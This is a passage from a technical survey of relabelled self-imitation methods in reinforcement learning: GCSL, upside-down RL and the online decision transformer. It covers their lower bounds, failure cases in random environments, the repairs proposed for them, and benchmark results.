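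J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

Here T is the number of steps, and C is a constant that does not depend on π. α is the largest total variation distance between π and π_old over all states, goals and horizons. For a given state, goal and horizon, this distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of actions.

The proof begins with a 2015 theorem by Schulman and colleagues, which bounds the performance of a new policy using data from an old one. It gives

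J(π) ≥ J_surr(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C₁

where J_surr is the average of log π(τ | g) over the old policy's attempts, counting only those that reached the requested goal g. Maximising J_surr is therefore filtered cloning without any relabelling.

Next, the proof adds the failures. Every failed trajectory enters the sum with its log-probability under the goal it did reach. A log-probability is never positive, so these terms can only lower the sum:

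J_surr(π) ≥ E_{τ∼π_old} [log π(τ | s_T)]

Finally, as in the EM derivation, the terms for the environment's responses do not depend on the policy, so they go into the constant, which leaves J_GCSL.

The penalty is large for tasks of realistic length. With T = 50, it equals 9,800α², so a distance of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.98, nearly the whole range of a probability. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that α may be large after any finite number of rounds. α would shrink to zero if the policies converged, but convergence is difficult to prove.

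The penalty is unnecessary, however, because of the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which Qin and Springenberg used for curated data. Applied to whole trajectories, it gives J(π) ≥ J_surr(π) + C₁ no matter how far the new policy has moved from the old one. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) + C holds without the α term.

### The looseness that relabelling adds

The remaining problem is the step that adds the failures, which lowers the bound by the old policy's failure rate times the average of −log π(τ | s_T) over the failed trajectories. This step is valid whether or not the failures are good demonstrations of anything, since adding any negative terms would lower the sum. Theorem 3.1 therefore shows that relabelled cloning maximises a lower bound, but gives no reason to prefer it to cloning the successes alone, which maximises a tighter one.

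Suppose a robot must go through whichever of two doors its user names, and its untrained policy chooses at random, so it obeys half the time. When the user asks for the left-hand door and the robot takes the right-hand one, relabelling turns the attempt into a demonstration of taking the right-hand door. After one round of exact cloning, the robot always obeys. The constant C is 0.85 here and there is no penalty, so the bound rises from 0.15 to 0.85 while the true probability of obeying rises from 0.5 to 1. Without relabelling, the bound would have started at exactly 0.5.

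Ghosh and colleagues show that part of this looseness is harmless. If the failed trajectories have the same distribution as the successful ones, adding them only multiplies the objective by a constant, and the best policy stays the same. This is the case with the two doors. The harmful part shrinks as failures become rare, or as the two distributions become more alike. Their formula for it is

2 × P(fail) × P(succeed) × D_TV(successes, failures) × average of |log π(τ | s_T)|

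where D_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of trajectories. One step in the derivation replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, which is not valid in general. Using the largest value of |log π(τ | s_T)| instead of the average repairs the formula, and the conclusion survives as long as that value is finite.

The bound is loosest at the beginning of training, when nearly every attempt fails. If the old policy never reaches the requested goals, the lower bound in Theorem 3.1 is zero or negative, which is uninformative because any probability satisfies it.

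### No guarantee of improvement

In reward-weighted regression, the lower bound equals the logarithm of the expected return at the current policy, so any increase in the bound also increases the return. With relabelling, the bound need not equal the true value at the current policy, so a higher bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. In the doors example, the bound is 0.15 when the true success probability is 0.5. The inequality alone would allow a new policy to raise the bound to 0.4 while its success probability fell to 0.45.

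The gradients differ for the same reason. When a policy clones only its fresh successes, the first gradient step is in the direction of the policy gradient. GCSL's gradient has a second term, which raises the probability of the failed trajectories under their new goals and can move the policy in a different direction. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) and *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) prove that repeating the procedure can make a policy worse.

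### Theorem 3.2: deterministic environments

Ghosh and colleagues have a stronger result for environments in which each action always has the same consequence. The data-collecting policy must have every action in its support. Let π* be the best possible policy, and suppose that the trained policy π is within a total variation distance of ε of the exact solution to the GCSL objective, in every state and for every goal and horizon. Theorem 3.2 states that

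J(π*) − J(π) < εT

The exact solution is optimal, because in a deterministic environment a recorded route to a goal always works again. The trained policy chooses a different action with probability at most ε at each step, so the chance of any deviation over T steps is at most εT. With 50 steps and ε = 0.001, the policy's success rate falls by less than 5 percentage points. With ε = 0.02, εT reaches 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

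Unlike Theorem 3.1, this theorem justifies relabelling. It does not require a loop, since any fixed dataset is enough if it comes from a policy with full support and training is nearly perfect everywhere. The 2025 paper by Štrupl and colleagues proves that the environment need not be perfectly deterministic. If it is close enough, the probability of reaching the goal remains near the optimum after any finite number of rounds. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and uses no neural networks.

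### Five simulated tasks

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving between four rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander, opening a cabinet door, and turning a valve with a nine-joint claw. Each attempt lasted 50 steps and was scored by its final distance from the goal. They compared GCSL with two reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO. TD3 learns the value of actions, and here it also used hindsight replay. PPO is a policy gradient method that cannot relabel goals, so it received a reward only when it came close to the requested goal.

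Across five random seeds per method, GCSL did much better than TD3 and PPO at pushing the block and turning the valve, and slightly better at Lunar Lander. PPO was slightly better at opening the door, where exploration matters less. GCSL was also less sensitive than TD3 to changes in network size and the number of training steps.

GCSL does not always beat hindsight replay, though. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that with relabelled data, Q-learning, another method that learns the value of actions, outperformed cloning. Simply combining the two made performance worse. Relabelling turns every recorded action into a demonstration of something, including actions that aren't worth copying, and cloning helped only when they restricted it to actions that the learned values rated as moving the agent closer to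 its goal.

### What happens without the loop

In an experiment that tests the loop directly, Ghosh and colleagues kept the relabelling and cloning but collected all the data with a fixed policy that chose every action with equal probability. Learning became much slower, and they concluded that collecting new data with the improved policy is crucial to GCSL.

This is consistent with Theorem 3.2, even though a policy that chooses all actions equally often has full support, because the theorem requires a nearly perfect fit in every state and a real dataset is finite. For example, a robot that moves left or right at random in a long corridor for 50 steps gets as far as 30 steps to the right in only about one attempt in 68,000. A dataset of 10,000 attempts will probably contain none that reach that far, even though the policy supports every action needed to get there.

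The loop can get there much sooner. Most random attempts end near the start, but a network can still learn from them that moving right leads to places on the right. If a user then requests a goal 30 steps away, the network may generalise and keep moving right, even if it doesn't reach the goal. The attempt goes into the dataset, and the next policy has examples from farther down the corridor. Each round extends the region the data cover well, which one round of cloning on random data cannot do.

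Ghosh and colleagues also tested two variants that restricted GCSL's training data. When they kept only the latest 10,000 steps, the policy still improved, but more slowly. When they relabelled only pairs of states at most three steps apart, performance fell. GCSL evidently does better when it can keep learning from early attempts, and it needs examples of long routes as well as short ones.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the loop from the effect of better data, because the fixed dataset was random. Yang and colleagues provide a comparison by training their weighted version of GCSL on two kinds of fixed data, one from random actions and the other from a trained policy with added noise. For moving a robot arm to a point, the random data were just as good, with an average return of 46.5 compared with 46.3. They were much worse for pushing an object (11.5 compared with 39.1)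 and for picking one up (8.1 compared with 34.4).

On the harder tasks, then, a good fixed dataset can provide much of what random data lack. The loop is most useful when no such dataset exists, because it can build one from random behaviour. It can also benefit from existing data. GCSL improved faster when Ghosh and colleagues started it with 200 expert demonstrations of pushing a block than when it started from scratch. TD3 barely improved on the policy it had cloned from the same demonstrations.

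### Exploration by accident

GCSL has no mechanism for seeking out new states. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it relies mainly on the randomness of its own policy to explore, and suggest giving more weight to novel trajectories. But their implementation chose actions at random only for the first 10,000 steps, or 200 attempts, and after that always took the policy's most probable action. From then on, new behaviour could come only from new goals, changes in the network and any randomness in the environment.

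Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, tested what happens when the early data are poor. Without an initial batch of random attempts, a policy that learned only from relabelled successes got stuck in a task with an obstacle. In another experiment, they first trained the policy for ten steps to move right regardless of the goal, and GCSL never recovered. Each move to the right became a correct demonstration of how to reach a place on the right, and the policy lost nearly all its randomness almost immediately.

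Their solution is to use each attempt twice. The policy still clones the attempt under the relabelled goal, but if the attempt ended far from the original goal, the policy also learns that the same actions were a poor choice for that goal. A second network estimates this distance from the number of steps that usually separate two states in the agent's own records. With this correction, the policy that had learned to move right recovered almost completely. Relabelled cloning alone could not correct the habit, because its data contained no record that the policy had missed the original goal.

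### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Upside-down reinforcement learning appeared at about the same time as GCSL. It conditions a policy on a requested reward and time limit, and the request can include a state to reach as well. In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) also proposed training on every pair of time steps, so that a single run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) treat GCSL as a restricted version of upside-down reinforcement learning, with a fixed time limit and only states as goals.

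Srivastava and colleagues tested the version that uses a target reward as the goal, running each method 20 times per task. It outperformed two standard algorithms in a video game about dodging attacks, but was much slower than its competitors at learning to balance a double pendulum. Its advantage was clearer when the reward arrived only at the end of each attempt, which made most of the other algorithms slow or unstable.

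They also checked whether a trained agent followed its commands or just scored as highly as it could. In Lunar Lander, the requested and achieved returns had a correlation of about 0.98, although most of the later training data had come from high-scoring attempts. Results varied widely between runs when they placed the command next to the other inputs, so they used networks in which the command scales or modifies the processing of the state.

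Schmidhuber described the basic algorithm only for deterministic environments. Srivastava and colleagues also used it in environments with some randomness, where it often worked well. But they warned that when the outcome depends on chance, a relabelled trajectory may not show the most reliable way to reach its result.

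## Cases where relabelled self-imitation fails to improve or gets worse

When results depend partly on chance, some relabelled attempts succeed by luck, and a policy that imitates them can become worse than the one that produced them.

### A drinks machine with unreliable buttons

Štrupl and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions and two outcomes in their 2022 paper on upside-down reinforcement learning. Their example works like a faulty drinks machine with a tea button and a coffee button. Each button gives the drink on its label 60% of the time and the other drink 40% of the time. A robot receives requests for tea and coffee equally often and presses one button per request. Its best strategy is to press the button that matches the request, which succeeds 60% of the time.

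Suppose the robot already does this, and its developers then run one round of relabelled cloning. Over 1,000 requests, the robot presses each button 500 times. Tea comes out 300 times after the tea button and 200 times after the coffee button. The relabelled data therefore contain 500 demonstrations of getting tea, 200 of which show the robot pressing the coffee button. After exact cloning, the robot presses the coffee button for 40% of tea requests and the tea button for 40% of coffee requests. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

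Further rounds change nothing, because the robot still presses each button half the time overall, so the next batch contains the same mixture of real demonstrations and accidents. A robot that starts by pressing buttons at random also reaches 52% after one round, up from 50%, and stays there. When Štrupl and colleagues simulated the loop with 10,000 attempts per round, the policy also stopped changing after the first round, apart from sampling noise.

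The result is different if the developers want only tea. They can request tea every time and clone only the attempts that produced it. For a robot that starts by pressing buttons at random, the probability of pressing the tea button then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69 and 0.77, and approaches 1.

If each button works with probability p, the best policy succeeds with probability p, while the relabelled loop's success rate settles at p² + (1 − p)². The drop is largest at p = 0.75, where success falls from 75% to 62.5%. It is about one percentage point when buttons work 99% of the time, and zero when they always work.

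### Averaging before improving

Eysenbach and colleagues explain the loss by splitting each round into two steps. The first step averages the old policies for all the tasks:

π_avg(a | s) = Σ_e w(e | s) × π_old(a | s, e)

Here e is an outcome that someone can request, and w(e | s) is the share of visits to situation s in which the request was e. The averaging happens because relabelling discards the original request. Once the robot's developers have relabelled its attempts, they can no longer tell a deliberate press of the coffee button from a mistaken one. The second step reweights the average policy by the chance of reaching each outcome:

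π_new(a | s, e) = π_avg(a | s) × P(e | s, a) / P(e | s)

This is the formula for conditioning on success, applied to the average policy, so the new policy for a task does at least as well at that task as the average policy did. But the old policy for the task may have been much better than the average. On the drinks machine, averaging lowers the success rate from 60% to 50%, and reweighting raises it only to 52%.

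Eysenbach and colleagues state three negative results. The new policy can fall short of the best possible one (Proposition 3.3), it can be worse at a task than the policy that collected the data (Proposition 3.4), and repeating the procedure can lower the chance of reaching the requested outcome in every round (Proposition 3.5). Their example has one situation, two equally common tasks and an action that can take any value along a line. In it, one round lowers the return by about 13%.

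A larger network or more data would not help, because the loss occurs even when training fits unlimited data exactly. The loss occurs only when tasks pass through the same situations but require different actions there. If the robot fetched tea in one room and coffee in another, each room's average would contain only one policy, so averaging would change nothing. If the tasks require similar actions, averaging can help, because the model can use data from each task to learn the others. Eysenbach and colleagues expect the most harm where starting situations and tasks vary widely and the environment is random.

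They also point out that their results conflict with the view that good performance requires repeating the procedure. Their results are compatible with the experiments in which GCSL learned more slowly without fresh data, because those experiments had limited data and the analysis assumes an unlimited amount.

### When one request is more common

For a single decision and exact training, it is possible to work out what the loop maximises. Write c(e) for the share of requests that ask for outcome e, and P(e) for the probability that the average policy produces it. Combining the two steps gives the next average policy:

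π_avg,new(a) = π_avg(a) × Σ_e c(e) × P(e | a) / P(e)

This is the EM update for estimating the proportions of a mixture. It never lowers the sum Σ_e c(e) log P(e), which is highest when the outcomes occur in the same proportions as the requests. So the loop brings the overall mix of outcomes closer to the mix of requests, whether or not each request gets the right outcome.

If there is only one request, matching the mix of requests means producing that outcome as often as possible, which is why the tea-only loop works. But if people request tea and coffee equally often, the robot's output already matches the requests because it makes equal amounts of both, so the loop produces no further improvement.

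Now suppose that 90% of requests are for tea. To match this, the machine would have to produce 90% tea. The closest it can get is 60%, if the robot always presses the tea button. Starting from the best policy, the success rates develop as follows:

| Rounds completed | Tea requests | Coffee requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 58.6% | 42.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% |
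| 3 | 59.2% | 41.7% | 57.5% |
| Limit | 60.0% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

Success on coffee requests falls in every round, as Proposition 3.5 allows. In the limit, the robot presses the tea button whatever the user asks for, so it is no longer goal-directed. A developer who tracked only the overall success rate would see a small drop and then a slow recovery.

Eysenbach and colleagues observed a similar effect in a simulated navigation task with two goals, one of which they requested nine times as often as the other. They calculated each update exactly, which ruled out sampling error. The loop learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one, because the average policy mostly moved towards the common goal.

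### Dividing out the average

Their repair, normalised outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, removes the averaging step. It trains two policies on the same data. One is the usual conditioned policy, π_clone. The other predicts actions without seeing any outcome, so it estimates π_avg. The new policy is then

π_new(a | s, e) ∝ π_old(a | s, e) × π_clone(a | s, e) / π_avg(a | s)

The ratio on the right is proportional to P(e | s, a), the chance of reaching outcome e after taking action a in state s. The repaired loop therefore reweights the old policy for the task, whereas the ordinary loop reweights the average of all the policies. To choose an action, the program samples several candidates from the old policy and picks one with probability proportional to its ratio.

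On the drinks machine, this makes the loop work for both requests at once. The ratio is 1.5 times as large for the matching button, so a robot that starts by choosing buttons at random presses the matching one with probability 0.6, 0.69 and 0.77 in successive rounds. A robot that starts with the best policy keeps it, because its old probability of pressing the wrong button is zero. The loop also works when the requests are uneven, because the average policy cancels out.

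Tasks with several decisions need a second change. P(e | s, a) is still calculated as if the average policy chose every action after the first, but the agent will actually follow the policy for the requested outcome. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore compare each attempt's probability under the policy for the outcome the agent was pursuing with its probability under the policy for the outcome it reached. If the ratio differs from 1 by more than a small amount ε, they discard the attempt as an example of reaching that outcome.

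With both changes, they prove that the policy's expected return eventually comes within

2γε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible value. Here γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The proof assumes finite numbers of situations, actions and tasks, and an exact fit in every round. It also needs a very strict filter. Returns in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00005. A filter that strict would discard nearly every attempt in which the two policies differ at all.

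In their main experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues set ε to infinity and kept every attempt, so the guarantee does not cover those results. In a separate test on one navigation task, filtering did not reduce performance.

The repaired loop solved the small problems on which the ordinary one failed. In a simulation with three actions and three tasks, the ordinary loop found the best policy for the first task, which only one action could solve, but its policies for the other two ended up worse than when it started. The repaired loop found the best policy for all three tasks. In the navigation task, it learned nearly optimal routes to both goals.

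On the tasks that Ghosh and colleagues had used to test GCSL, however, the median improvement from the repair was only 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues suspected that these tasks were easy for GCSL because their goals and actions were spread fairly evenly, so they made two unbalanced versions. In one, they restricted the range of goals, and the repair raised the median return by 62%. In the other, they used data from a trained policy that took its preferred action only 5% of the time and a random alternative otherwise, and the improvement was 149%. Because that dataset was fixed, the result shows that the repair corrects for skewed data but does not measure how much it would improve a self-imitation loop.

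### Why chance matters

Štrupl and colleagues independently found the same average policy when they rewrote upside-down reinforcement learning as a sequence of exact updates. They used it to prove that the loop cannot reach the best policy in a large class of random environments.

In the drinks machine example, a robot that presses the tea button for 99% of tea requests has odds of 99 to 1. Reweighting multiplies the average policy's odds by only 1.5, so to reach 99 to 1, the average policy would already have to favour the tea button by 66 to 1. It cannot also favour the coffee button by 66 to 1, as the same accuracy on coffee requests would require.

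Štrupl and colleagues consider a situation with one step left and two goals that share no best action. If every action has some chance of reaching each goal, the successive policies cannot converge to optimal ones. As outcomes depend more on chance, the actions' success rates become more similar, and reweighting separates the actions less. When outcomes are certain, reweighting multiplies a wrong action's probability by zero, so the average policy can be almost anything as long as it sometimes takes the right action.

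The proof covers only goals with one step remaining. Upside-down reinforcement learning also averages over attempts with different time limits, and Štrupl and colleagues note that this could cause further errors.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Chance causes a related problem when a policy is conditioned on a return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action and a gamble. Suppose the safe action gives 5 points, and the gamble gives 10 points one time in five and otherwise nothing. A policy conditioned on a return of 10 always gambles and averages 2 points.

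Repeating the cycle does not correct this. If the user keeps requesting 10, the next batch contains only gambles, and the model again learns to gamble from the trajectories that reach 10.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) addressed this problem for decision transformers. According to a 2025 paper by Štrupl and colleagues, its method replaces the return with a feature of the trajectory that does not depend on the environment's randomness. A neural network learns this feature through adversarial training, in which models train against each other. The method then groups trajectories by the feature and labels each group with its average return. In the example above, the certain payment and the gamble would form two groups, labelled 5 and 2. A request for 5 leads to the certain payment, and no group has the label 10 because no action reliably produces that return.

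Training mainly on the attempts with the highest returns, as Srivastava and colleagues did, can make the problem better or worse. According to the 2025 paper, it can hurt when high returns are rare even under the best policy and attempts to get them often end badly, because the agent then neglects behaviour that earns moderate returns but does better on average. It can help when returns are only 0 or 1, because eventually every stored attempt is one in which the agent was asked to succeed and did. The procedure then becomes reward-weighted regression.

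### Environments that are nearly deterministic

Many practical environments are only slightly random. In the same 2025 paper, Štrupl and colleagues study how well the loop performs in them, using a single mathematical framework that covers upside-down reinforcement learning, GCSL and related methods.

They prove that one exact round is enough in a deterministic environment, and that a little randomness lowers the success rate only slightly after any fixed number of rounds.

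The policy itself can still change abruptly. In one of their examples, two of three actions lead to the same outcome. When the environment is exactly deterministic, the second-round policy for that outcome takes each of those two actions half the time. A tiny amount of noise changes the split to 75% and 25% or to 33% and 67%, depending on the kind of noise. Both actions work, so the split doesn't affect the success rate, and their theorem therefore tracks only the total probability of all the best actions.

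In some random environments, the success rate itself jumps when the outcome probabilities change slightly. In another of their examples, also with three actions, the first always produces outcome 1, the second always produces outcome 2, and the third produces either with equal probability. Half the requests are for outcome 1 and half are for outcome 3, which never occurs. After two rounds starting from random choice, 43.75% of all requests succeed. If the first two actions have even the slightest chance of producing outcome 3, about 47.4% or 46.2% succeed, depending on which of the two produces it more often.

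The jump happens because the training data for outcome 3 change completely. If the outcome is impossible, the data contain no examples of it, and the policy responds to requests for it at random. If it is extremely rare, the few examples fully determine how the policy responds to half of all requests. Those responses enter the average policy, which then affects how the next policy responds to requests for outcome 1. With any realistic amount of data, the rare examples would probably never appear, so this instability comes partly from assuming unlimited data.

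Such jumps do not occur in every random environment. In the examples, some outcomes have a probability of exactly zero, which puts these environments at the boundary of the space of environments. If every action has a positive probability of leading to every next state, the policy and its success rate after any finite number of rounds vary smoothly with the environment.

Repeating the loop indefinitely is harder to analyse. Štrupl and colleagues prove that the policy ends up close to optimal in nearly deterministic environments, but their proof covers only two special cases, and the general case remains open. In the first case, training attempts can begin from every relevant combination of situation, goal and remaining time. In the second, each such combination has exactly one best action. They remark that the second case seems rare in grid worlds, which often have several equally short routes.

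They also calculate how close to deterministic the environment has to be, and their bounds are very cautious. For tasks of up to ten steps with a single best action everywhere and 100 equally likely starting combinations, the bound for the second case applies only if each action has less than about one chance in three million of an unexpected result. The drinks machine meets both conditions and loses only about one percentage point even when its buttons fail 1% of the time, so real performance can be much better than the bounds suggest.

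A regularised version of the loop avoids the special cases. After each round, it mixes the new policy with a small share ε of random choice:

π_new = (1 − ε) × π_clone + ε × (random choice)

(This ε is unrelated to the filter in the repair above.) Štrupl and colleagues chose this form to approximate the online decision transformer, which also encourages randomness in its policy. Because every action keeps a positive probability, the agent never stops visiting the relevant situations. They prove that in any finite, nearly deterministic environment, repeated rounds bring this policy close to an optimal policy mixed with the same share of random choice.

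The random share prevents the policy from becoming fully optimal, even in a deterministic environment where the plain loop would be perfect. With ε = 0.1, four actions and one right choice at each step, the policy makes the right choice 92.5% of the time. On a ten-step route where any mistake misses the goal, it succeeds only 46% of the time. A smaller ε reduces this loss, but the guarantee then requires an environment closer to deterministic.

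Both papers by Štrupl and colleagues cover only environments with finitely many situations and actions. They assume unlimited data and a policy that can represent any probabilities, so they leave out sampling error and the way neural networks generalise. Their negative results show that the loop can fail even under these ideal conditions. The positive results are harder to apply to a trained network, which may fit its data poorly even if the environment is deterministic.

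### The lower bound and reward-weighted regression

The lower bound that Ghosh and colleagues proved for GCSL remains valid in all these cases. For the robot that starts with the best policy, the bound without its penalty term is

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) + 0.6

Before training, the right-hand side is minus infinity because the relabelled data contain button presses that the robot gives zero probability. After one round, the bound rises to about −0.07, the highest value it can reach, while the true success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.52. The inequality holds throughout, but it is uninformative because the bound is negative.

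Ghosh and colleagues also argued that the harmful part of this looseness shrinks as failures become rare. Failures never become rare on the drinks machine, because 40% of attempts fail even under the best policy. The argument is more reassuring where failures come mostly from a lack of skill, because learning makes those failures rarer.

Reward-weighted regression avoids the problem because it never mixes the policies for different requests. Štrupl and colleagues show that relabelled cloning becomes reward-weighted regression if it keeps only the attempts that reached the requested goal in the requested time. For tea requests, the robot would then clone the 300 presses of the tea button that produced tea and ignore the 200 accidents from coffee requests. The policy for each request improves as it did in the tea-only loop. The proof that reward-weighted regression converges to the best policy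 therefore applies even when outcomes depend on chance.

Stricter labels leave a much smaller dataset. Eysenbach and colleagues measured this trade-off in a one-dimensional grid where an agent learned to move far to the left or far to the right. In one version, every position except the start counted as a success for one of the two tasks. In the other, only the outermost positions counted, and the researchers discarded everything else. The stricter labels produced worse policies when data was scarce but better ones when it was plentiful. This suggests that relabelling is most useful early in training, when successes are rare, and that filtering works better once the policy succeeds often enough to supply its own examples.

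## The online decision transformer

The decision transformer learns from a fixed set of recordings, so it makes only one round of progress. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) lets it generate its own data and keep training. The system relabels each attempt with the return it achieved, much as GCSL relabels attempts with the goal they reached. But while collecting data, it always requests the same return, twice that of an expert. The drinks machine got worse because relabelling mixed the policies for different requests, and here there is only one request.

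### One round of training

The system works as follows:

1. Pretrain a decision transformer on recorded trajectories. Its input is the states of the last 20 steps and the return still to be collected at each of them, and its output is a probability distribution over actions.
2. Fill a buffer with the recorded trajectories that have the highest returns (1,000 of them for the walking robots).
3. Run one complete episode with the current policy, requesting twice the expert's return. For the one-legged hopper this means 7,200 points instead of 3,600. After each step, subtract the reward just received from the request.
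4. Replace the requested returns in this trajectory with the returns that actually followed, and put it in the buffer in place of the oldest trajectory.
5. Make 300 training updates that raise the probability of the actions in the buffer, given the relabelled returns. Then go back to step 3.

Every update is imitation, so any improvement must come from the trajectories the model imitates and the return it is conditioned on. The buffer starts with the highest-return trajectories from the offline data. Training also samples long trajectories more often than short ones. In the hopper task, an episode ends when the hopper falls over, so longer trajectories tend to have higher returns. This makes the sampling similar to the weighting in reward-weighted regression.

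No trajectory in the buffer has the requested return of 7,200. Bayes' rule can't be applied to a return that never occurs, so the network has to extrapolate from its highest-scoring examples. In practice, the exact number mattered little. When Zheng and colleagues requested the expert's return instead of twice that, the final scores on ten datasets changed by at most about 5 points. Much higher requests lowered the return slightly and made it more variable. Raising the request gradually as the returns in the buffer rose worked less well than using a fixed high request.

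Relabelling mattered more. Without it, the hopper's score soon levelled off well below the full system's. If attempts aren't relabelled, each one counts as a demonstration of the return requested, however badly it went, and the model clones its own behaviour without learning which attempts were good.

### Keeping the policy random

The original decision transformer always gives the same action for the same input. The online version predicts a mean and a spread for each of the robot's joints and samples from them when it collects data. Training also keeps the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, above a minimum β. The loss is

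−log π(a | s, g) − λH

where g is the return still to be collected, H is the entropy and λ is a weight that training adjusts. If the entropy falls below β, λ rises and later updates favour more varied actions. If it is above β, λ falls towards zero. Zheng and colleagues set β to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −3 for the hopper. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) If all three joints have the same spread, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 for torques between −1 and 1.

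The minimum applies to the average over 20 steps. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with a similar rule, applies its minimum at every step. Averaging lets a policy be precise where a mistake would make the robot fall and vary its actions more elsewhere.

Zheng and colleagues compared this system with a deterministic version on the hopper. With a small network, the deterministic version began to decline after about 600,000 online steps. With a large one, it improved at first, then quickly got worse and fluctuated, while the original stochastic version remained stable. They attribute the difference to exploration. Like GCSL without random actions, a deterministic policy rarely tries anything new, so the buffer probably fills with nearly identical trajectories, with few examples of recovering from a small error.

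### Results after 200,000 steps

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on the D4RL benchmark, where expert performance scores about 100. The "medium" data come from a policy that had reached about a third of expert performance. The "medium-replay" data contain the attempts recorded during that policy's training, including the early failures. They compared the system with implicit Q-learning, which learns the value of actions from recorded data and clones the better ones.

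| Robot and data | Online decision transformer: pretrained | After 200,000 online steps | Implicit Q-learning: pretrained | After 200,000 online steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 66.95 | 97.54 | 63.81 | 66.79 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 86.64 | 88.89 | 92.13 | 96.23 |
| Walker, medium | 72.19 | 76.79 | 79.89 | 80.33 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 68.92 | 76.86 | 73.67 | 70.55 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.72 | 42.16 | 47.37 | 47.41 |
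| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 39.99 | 40.42 | 44.10 | 44.14 |
| Ant, medium | 91.33 | 90.79 | 99.92 | 100.85 |
| Ant, medium-replay | 86.56 | 91.57 | 91.21 | 91.36 |
| Total | 555.30 | 605.02 | 592.10 | 597.66 |

The online decision transformer gained 49.7 points in total and implicit Q-learning gained 5.6, but their final totals were similar because implicit Q-learning started higher. More than 30 of the 49.7 points came from one dataset, hopper-medium. Without that dataset, implicit Q-learning would have the higher final total, 530.9 to 507.5.

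Still, on hopper the loop clearly exceeded the average behaviour in its data. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* that the recorded runs average 44 points, with a standard deviation of 12. Pretraining raised the score to 67, and the loop added another 31 points.

The half-cheetah, by contrast, did not improve, possibly because two of the system's three ways of favouring good attempts have no effect on this robot. Its episodes always last 1,000 steps, so sampling by length favours none of them. The medium dataset contains a million steps, or 1,000 episodes, so the "best 1,000" are all of them. Only the request for a high return remains, and the 200 new episodes replace just a fifth of the buffer. More progress was possible on this task, since soft actor-critic reached 55.73 in the same number of online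 steps without any recordings.

The system also learned to guide a four-legged robot through a small maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. On the AntMaze-umaze data, its score rose from 53.1 to 88.5, close to implicit Q-learning's 89.5. On AntMaze-umaze-diverse, where the recordings have varied starting points and goals, its score rose from 50.2 to 56.0 in the main results, although an appendix gives the final score as 58.19. Implicit Q-learning's score fell from 64.4 to 56.8 on the same data.

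### The request loses its influence

After pretraining on the hopper-medium data, the requested return still controlled how well the robot hopped. When Zheng and colleagues tried a wide range of requests, the achieved return rose until the request reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale, then levelled off. After online training, it levelled off once the request reached about 0.1, so requesting a poor run produced nearly the same good run as requesting an excellent one. Extremely high requests lowered the score slightly.

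Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of the model. The pretrained network had learned a wide range of behaviour, from poor to good, and the request determined which behaviour it produced. Online training concentrated the network on a narrow range of returns and possibly on a single policy.

They support this reading with an argument about what happens if training converges. Eventually the whole buffer consists of actions that the policy took in response to the one high request, g_online. Relabelling records these actions under the returns they achieved, g_real. Leaving aside the entropy term, the network then minimises

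E[−log π(a | s, g_real)], with a sampled from π(· | s, g_online)

Training therefore moves the network's response to each return it achieves closer to its response to the one return it is asked for. Zheng and colleagues did not establish whether training converges. The later proof by Štrupl and colleagues covers an idealised version in nearly deterministic environments.

The formula alone does not explain why the request stops mattering, because the labels could still carry information. Suppose a robot can walk for 50 points or run for 100, and its recordings contain equal numbers of both. The label then reveals which action the robot took, so a network has to use it to predict the action. Now suppose the loop has reduced walking to one in 1,000 attempts on average. Exact conditioning on a return of 50 would still produce walking, since every attempt with that return is a walk. But a buffer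 of 1,000 attempts has about a 37% chance of containing no walks, and without any, nothing in the data connects a request for 50 with walking.

The remaining labels are much less informative. If one episode earns 98 points and another 102 because of small accidents, the return no longer helps predict the action. The network can ignore the return without increasing its loss, and it may then run even when the requested return is 50, because it has been trained only on running.

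In this experiment, online training made a conditioned predictor much more like an ordinary optimised policy. The pretrained model could hop badly or well, depending on the return the user requested. After online training, it hopped well by default. The preference for high returns was originally in the request, but repeatedly collecting data under high-return requests moved it into the network's weights. A user who relied on the request to limit the robot's performance would have lost most of that control, even though every training step was still supervised prediction.

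This evidence comes from one robot and one dataset, and the effect isn't inevitable. Srivastava and colleagues' Lunar Lander agents still followed commands after training, but their commands had changed as training progressed. Zheng and colleagues requested the same high return in every episode, so their loop collected little data on how to respond to other requests.

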